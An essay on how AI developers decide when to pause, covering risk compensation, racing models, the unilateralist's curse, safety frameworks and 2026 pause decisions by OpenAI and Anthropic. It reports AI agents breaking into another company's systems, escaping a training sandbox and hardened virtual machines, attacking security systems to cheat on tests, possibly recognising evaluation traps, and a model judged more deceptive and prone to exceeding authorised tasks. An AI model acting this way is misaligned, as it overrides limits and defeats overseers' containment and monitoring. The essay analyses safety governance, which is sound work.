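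It is hard to say what compelling evidence of safety would look like. Rowe and Martin could test their bacteria on mice in a sealed laboratory, but the equivalent test for mirror life would require someone to make the organism first. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but a strong response to a few molecules wouldn't establish that a body could fight off a living bacterium. The scientists may therefore consider every way of getting compelling evidence unsafe, and the pause could be permanent. They would presumably accept that, given what they think is at stake.

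### Spending safety on something else

People who feel safer sometimes take more risks, which is known as risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously. Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, and seat belts clearly save lives. But in a 1980s trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes had become more aggressive.

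Unlike better brakes, which make a car safer, a reassuring test result doesn't change the AI model, so a developer that responds by doing more with the model will increase the total risk. This may still be the right decision if the developer had been too cautious. After 1979, for example, biologists did more experiments under looser rules, and as far as anyone knows the benefits were much larger than the harm.

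Suppose a developer accepts a risk of up to 1%, the limit in the earlier break-even example, and stops a project because its risk is 2%. Safety research then lowers the risk to 0.9%, so the developer continues. The research has raised the total risk from zero to 0.9%, which is an improvement under the developer's rule. If five developers do the same with similar projects, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4.4%. If the five projects together benefit the world about as much as one would, society has accepted far more risk than any of the developers would have accepted alone.

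Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled what happens when competing developers all learn more about safety. Developers in their model must trade safety against performance. Better safety knowledge lowers the total risk if they keep most of the gain as safety, but can raise it if they put enough of the gain into performance.

A simpler calculation illustrates the problem. Let a developer's prize be proportional to its model's performance, p, and let the chance of disaster be r × p, with the developer losing the prize in a disaster. On average it gets

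p × (1 − r × p)

The developer does best by setting performance p to 1/(2r), where r is the risk per unit of performance and the chance of disaster is 50%. If research halves r, the developer's best response is to double p, which uses the whole safety gain for performance and keeps the chance of disaster at 50%. If customers have no use for the extra performance, the developer leaves p unchanged and the risk falls to 25%. Better safety knowledge therefore helps most when developers have little to gain from more performance, which is not how AI companies describe their situation.

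### What racing developers do with information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a different kind of knowledge, namely what teams in an AI race know about each other's capability. In their model, each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, teams don't care who wins safely, while if e is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

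Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. It would then win safely with a probability of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e with probability s. It therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. When e is 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 20% with a lead of 0.8.

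The table gives the average chance of disaster when e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With only one rival, a team that knows nothing won't find it worth the danger to cut its precautions, because it can't tell whether doing so would win the race. But a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much to cut.

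More information can also reduce the risk. If a published assessment shows that the leader is far ahead, the leader can be careful with less risk of losing. When rivalry is milder, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. For two teams with e at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private.

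System cards and risk reports are meant to inform the public about how dangerous an AI model is, but competitors can also learn from them how capable it is. In this theoretical model of the AI race, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous when the leading companies are close together.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions: precautions always slow a team down, the teams cannot make agreements, and each team knows exactly how safe its own system is. Because of the last assumption, the model does not cover developers who have been wrongly reassured. The road studies observed real drivers, but the claim that AI developers behave the same way still rests mostly on models.

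### When one developer is enough

Even if no developer is racing or reckless, a dangerous step can go ahead because one of them misjudges it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a step is dangerous, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 41%. That chance rises to 65% with ten developers and 88% with 20.

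Real developers' errors are not independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one proceeds would be closer to 10%. This lower chance is not very reassuring, because if the test misled one developer, all five might proceed.

An obvious remedy is to require agreement, but developers can also wrongly judge a safe step dangerous. The table assumes that each has a 10% chance of doing so.

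| Who has to judge the step safe | A dangerous step goes ahead | A safe step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority rule does well on both counts here. If a disaster would be much worse than losing a safe project, requiring four or five votes might still be better. Any such rule needs a way to stop a developer that loses the vote, and it faces the same competition law problem as Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme.

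Bostrom and colleagues also suggest remedies that don't need a vote. Developers could share and discuss their evidence before anyone acts, although some evidence is dangerous to share and some is commercially valuable. A developer could also treat other developers' restraint as evidence of danger. If it initially thinks a step is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and its own assessment, which is right 90% of the time, is that the step is safe, the chance of danger is 10%. If it learns that four equally good assessors all concluded that the step was dangerous, the chance rises to 99.9%. The calculation fails if the others held back for some other reason, such as a lack of money or computing power.

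Finally, a developer could defer to the group even when it remains convinced the group is wrong. But the group is sometimes wrong, and a lone dissenter with better evidence would still have to give way.

The curse is a result about probabilities, and people can avoid it. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium even though many protested against it. A respected committee had asked them to wait, a meeting was already planned for early the next year, and their careers depended on their colleagues' good opinion. AI companies have investors and much larger sums at stake, so the precedent may not apply to them.

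### Safe by comparison with competitors

A developer can also reassure itself that its model adds little to the danger others have already created. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety frameworks of 13 organisations as of October 2025. At least six of the frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

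OpenAI's version is among the more careful. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta's framework is looser in one respect, because a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". That becomes harder to show as similar models come onto the market.

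There is some sense in judging a model by the risk it adds to what already exists. Blocking a dangerous answer achieves little if a rival's model gives the same answer freely, and Anthropic made a related argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk, which is why Gryphon took this approach with viruses. Some European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But as Williams and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

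To use the argument properly, a company has to be right that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and they keep many safeguards secret. If a company is 80% sure of each judgement and the three are independent, it should be only 51% sure that all three are correct.

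The last judgement is probably the hardest. Williams and colleagues explain that the risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the third condition is unlikely to hold. Accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, cause more harm when more people use poorly guarded models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one will escape.

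The argument can also weaken standards across the industry, even when each company applies it honestly. One careless developer can lead the others to cut their safeguards to its level to keep up. Standards may also slip gradually. If companies take turns making seemingly minor changes that each raise the total risk by 10%, ten changes will multiply it by about 2.6. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the least careful developer limits the first problem but not the second, since that developer may keep lowering its standards.

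These predictions come from reasoning about incentives. Williams and colleagues analysed what the policies allow and did not document any company lowering its safeguards in this way. The best remedy would be for companies to state the total risk alongside the comparison, so that readers could see whether a small amount was being added to a tolerable or an intolerable risk.

### Checking whether reassurance was warranted

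As with the particle colliders, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that people were right to feel reassured. A more informative test is whether the evidence could have come out differently and kept the pause in place. The experts at Falmouth could have concluded that K-12 might become dangerous, and Rowe and Martin's mice could have fallen ill. But the government tied the end of the gain-of-function pause to a new policy, which officials could write regardless of how large the risk turned out to be.

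Data from after the restart can also help. NSABB recommended that the government consider a system for collecting reports of laboratory accidents, and one of Gryphon's analysts asked that the system include near misses. With enough reports, someone could compare the predicted number of accidents with the actual number and correct the estimates before a serious accident happens.

An AI developer could check itself for risk compensation by writing down, before an assessment, how long it plans to test the model, how many people will use the model and what systems the model will have access to. If the developer shortens the tests or widens access after a reassuring result, it should estimate the risk again, because the original assessment did not cover the new conditions.

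## What AI developers concluded and what they stopped

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework that describes how they will look for dangerous abilities in their models and what they will do if they find them. An outsider who wants to know when a company will pause would start with its framework.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a framework should state how much protection each level of danger requires, and commit the company to pausing if it can't provide that protection.

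Most of the frameworks are much vaguer. They use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, often because they use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive post for managing risk, and seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

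Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would reach only 54%. Anthropic's score predates its February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause.

The scores measure what companies have written, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. The wording also matters legally, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised only to consider pausing would be hard to fine for not pausing, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

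### Seven decisions

The table lists decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the second half of 2026. Several concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that is supposed to keep a model away from outside systems.

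| Decision | Finding | Stated certainty | What stopped | How long | What let work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents broke into another company's systems | It happened | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra may have "Critical" hacking ability | "Cannot rule out" | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Case by case; 28 August for the largest training run | Meeting the new rules |
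| OpenAI, 1 September | Astra has "Critical" hacking ability | "We now believe" | Nothing new, but OpenAI restricted some features | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, September | An agent escaped from a training sandbox | It happened | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until some time in October, it seems | Stronger containment |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in alignment tests | Below company standards | The model's October release | OpenAI shelved it | A later model came out in November |
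| Anthropic, November | Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biology threshold | Threshold not crossed | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, November | Alignment and security fell short of a new standard | No incident, or credible concern about one | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better alignment and security |

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume.

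Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, was not involved, but it did so well in hacking tests in early August that OpenAI had to decide whether it had reached "Critical", a level above any OpenAI had assigned to a model's hacking ability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

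According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments when it concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day and paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

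"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim, as the example of the 300 failed attempts showed, but it was enough to stop work here because OpenAI had accepted the burden of proof. OpenAI took 25 more days to reach a firm conclusion. If its rule had required proof of danger before a pause, it could have continued all its work on Astra under the old security controls during those days.

The pause was only partial, as some training and testing of Astra already met the new rules and continued. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and the "preliminary evidence" about Astra. Its September account linked the two-week pause only to the break-in,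 so it is unclear how much the assessment of Astra contributed to the slowdown.

OpenAI also set a rule for individual alarms. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to confirm a breach first, and a short pause disrupts work little enough that the company can tolerate many false alarms. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

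OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when someone opened a web page file in a well-protected browser. In another test, it started with an ordinary user account on a well-protected operating system and gained full control.

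These demonstrations of danger are much stronger evidence than OpenAI had on 7 August, yet it did not announce a new halt. It had restarted the largest training run four days earlier, and it planned to release Astra soon, with the most advanced hacking features limited to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI was by then sure that Astra could do serious harm, but it also believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI could no longer argue inability, so its case for releasing Astra rested on control and trustworthiness.

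The evidence for those safeguards was harder to interpret than the evidence of danger. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters for requests the model doesn't refuse, but attackers can look for tricks that work and reuse them.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra would misbehave as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had. It gave the model extremely difficult hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests. By the rule of three, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean tests, or 0.3% after 1,000. Astra could also have recognised the trap and behaved better than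 it would elsewhere.

### An escape, new guidelines and a shelved model

Later in September, an AI agent at OpenAI escaped from a training sandbox. The company again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It had restarted its largest run only weeks earlier, on the grounds that its new security requirements were in place. Even if the agent came from a different run, the escape is evidence that OpenAI had been too confident in its containment.

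By 23 October, OpenAI was describing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it would resume with stronger defences. It had built offline training environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This is a more demanding test than checking that the requirements have been met, because capable attackers may show that the company is wrong about its defences.

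On 28 September, at about the time it disclosed the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are too poorly understood for arguments as rigorous as those in aviation.

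The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process is meant to work:

1. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned (behaving as intended), contained and monitored.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.
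4. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately begins a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The default is not to start a run, and to stop it whenever the argument for it breaks down. Because any reviewer can veto a run, the rule is also stricter than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a run, all three would approve a dangerous one only 0.1% of the time, but at least one would block a safe one 27% of the time. But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes. The dissenting report should help them catch these mistakes, as long as its author is free to be blunt.

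Under OpenAI's guidelines, the leaders responsible for a run would also be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and their response to any incidents. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

The day OpenAI published the guidelines, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

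OpenAI based this decision on tests of how the model tended to behave, whereas the August pause depended on a dangerous ability. The results were bad, and such results are hard to explain away. The model's good behaviour was supposed to be one of the safeguards, so the developer can't argue that its safeguards will make up for bad behaviour. The setback was also limited, since OpenAI could train a replacement, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

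### Mythos 5.2 and the threshold that nobody crossed

Anthropic decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

His agreement supports Anthropic if the question is whether the evidence makes it likely that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. But work on Astra slowed because nobody could rule out a dangerous ability, and by that standard his doubt about the method counts in favour of a halt. Both companies had incomplete evidence, and their conclusions depended partly on which question they set out to answer.

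The finding on Mythos 5.2 probably mattered less than it would have two years earlier, because Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. It did pause the general release of new frontier models in November, but that was to improve its filters against misuse.

### A delay with no finding of danger

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect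 its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

This pause was based on low confidence in the safeguards for a model that did not exist yet. Nobody could test that model for danger, so a rule that required a bad test result before pausing could not have caused the delay. Improving security is also most useful before training starts, because there is nothing to steal until then.

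Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the delay would slow AI as a whole. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of six weeks. They think this estimate is slightly too low.

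The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues, so researchers presumably keep finding better methods while the run is on hold and can use them when it starts. Halting all research and development would have a much larger effect. The figure is also a model's forecast of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days means little.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a six-week delay might erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival but barely change when the world gets dangerous AI. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic spends the six weeks fixing serious weaknesses, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives just as soon.

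Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company continues it as AI takes over more of the research, when it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

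A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, no matter how reassuring its test results are or how confident anyone is in its safety. This allows some time for evidence of problems to emerge before the model is used to help build its successor.

### Whether firmer findings led to longer halts

Developers did not consistently pause longer when they were more certain of danger. The firm finding about Astra came with plans for a release, while the tentative one stopped work. Anthropic's halt was the longest with an announced length, though no finding of danger preceded it. The Hugging Face break-in, which certainly happened, led to a general pause of two weeks.

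By the time OpenAI reached its firm conclusion about Astra, it had already spent weeks improving its safeguards in response to the tentative one, so this case doesn't show that weaker findings cause longer halts. A fair comparison would need two similar models with the same safeguards but different levels of certainty about the danger.

A little doubt about safety was enough to start a halt. After that, how certain the company was of the danger made little visible difference, and the length of the halt seems to have depended more on how long it took to fix the problem. OpenAI restarted work as each part met the new security rules, and Anthropic estimated that it needed at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A halt ended when the company was confident enough in its safeguards.

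The September escape complicates this explanation. It happened after OpenAI had judged its protections good enough to resume, and the second pause seems to have lasted longer than the two-week pause in August. OpenAI may have demanded stronger evidence the second time, or building offline environments may just have taken longer.

Seven decisions by two companies are too few to settle whether confidence in safety assessments affects pauses. Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, which have more reason to publicise a halt than a decision to carry on. They may have privately considered and rejected other pauses. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people see Astra. According to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. A model officially considered too good at hacking to release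 in full is an effective advertisement for such a product.

A company could also have paused for reasons that had little to do with its confidence in an assessment. Competition discouraged pauses, while incidents and public alarm encouraged them. Axios reported in August that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus and that OpenAI's agents had breached internal systems. In late September, OpenAI's sandbox pause, its new guidelines and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra all became public within about a day.

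### What each company treats as the default

In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed AI could be built safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This makes continuing the default. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can be built safely does not believe that it can't, so their doubt would not trigger a stop. It would take even more to change a belief about what is possible, since a developer could find that its current model is dangerous, or that its safeguards don't work, and still believe that a more careful effort would succeed.

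In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. A company that shared Lifland's view might have stopped already.

Amodei's remark in brackets is about AI development as a whole, and he is stricter about individual steps. Anthropic delayed its training run because its protections fell short of a standard, without having to conclude that safe AI was impossible. The legislation he proposes would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

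On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for all frontier developers. Its first principle is to limit how much more capable than people AI becomes, with limits that change over time. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", as quoted by Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*.

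Under this approach, developers stop by default at each threshold until they have shown enough evidence of safety. A developer that was 50% sure of its safeguards would presumably have to wait. OpenAI also suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Losing the ability to check a model would then be a reason to stop, whereas it would make stopping less likely under a rule that requires evidence of danger.

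The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, thinks it amounts to having no limits. He is right that nothing in it would stop anyone today, but a rule with this structure could become strict if someone supplied these details.

A limit that depends on confidence can also change for bad reasons. Competing developers would all benefit from greater confidence, so they would have an incentive to produce reassuring evidence. Confidence can also fall, as it presumably did when the agent escaped in September, and a limit that could only loosen would not tighten in response.

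OpenAI wants to track progress towards the limits with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Constantin quotes the company calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". A single score would be easier to compare than the results of dozens of tests. But perplexity measures general ability, so someone would still have to judge how dangerous a model with a given score could be and whether its safeguards were good enough.

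The two companies may not be as far apart as their wording suggests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and calls for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Amodei's legislative proposals include blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Both companies would accept stopping by default if the rule applied to everyone. For now, each decides for itself when its own evidence is good enough.

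### Asking someone else to check

Outside researchers have called for independent checks on these judgements. Stelling and colleagues warn that without more binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company's precautions are adequate. Lifland and colleagues support three of Amodei's proposals: mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees.

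Both companies have begun the last of these voluntarily. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which should make it harder for OpenAI to keep an unwelcome conclusion private.

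Lifland and his colleagues doubt that such checks would produce clear answers soon. They think disputed judgement calls about whether to block a model are unavoidable because people know so little about assessing these risks. So they would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than use safety cases to set the pace of development, since a cap doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is safe. They still want the government to be able to block models, because they trust it more than they trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.
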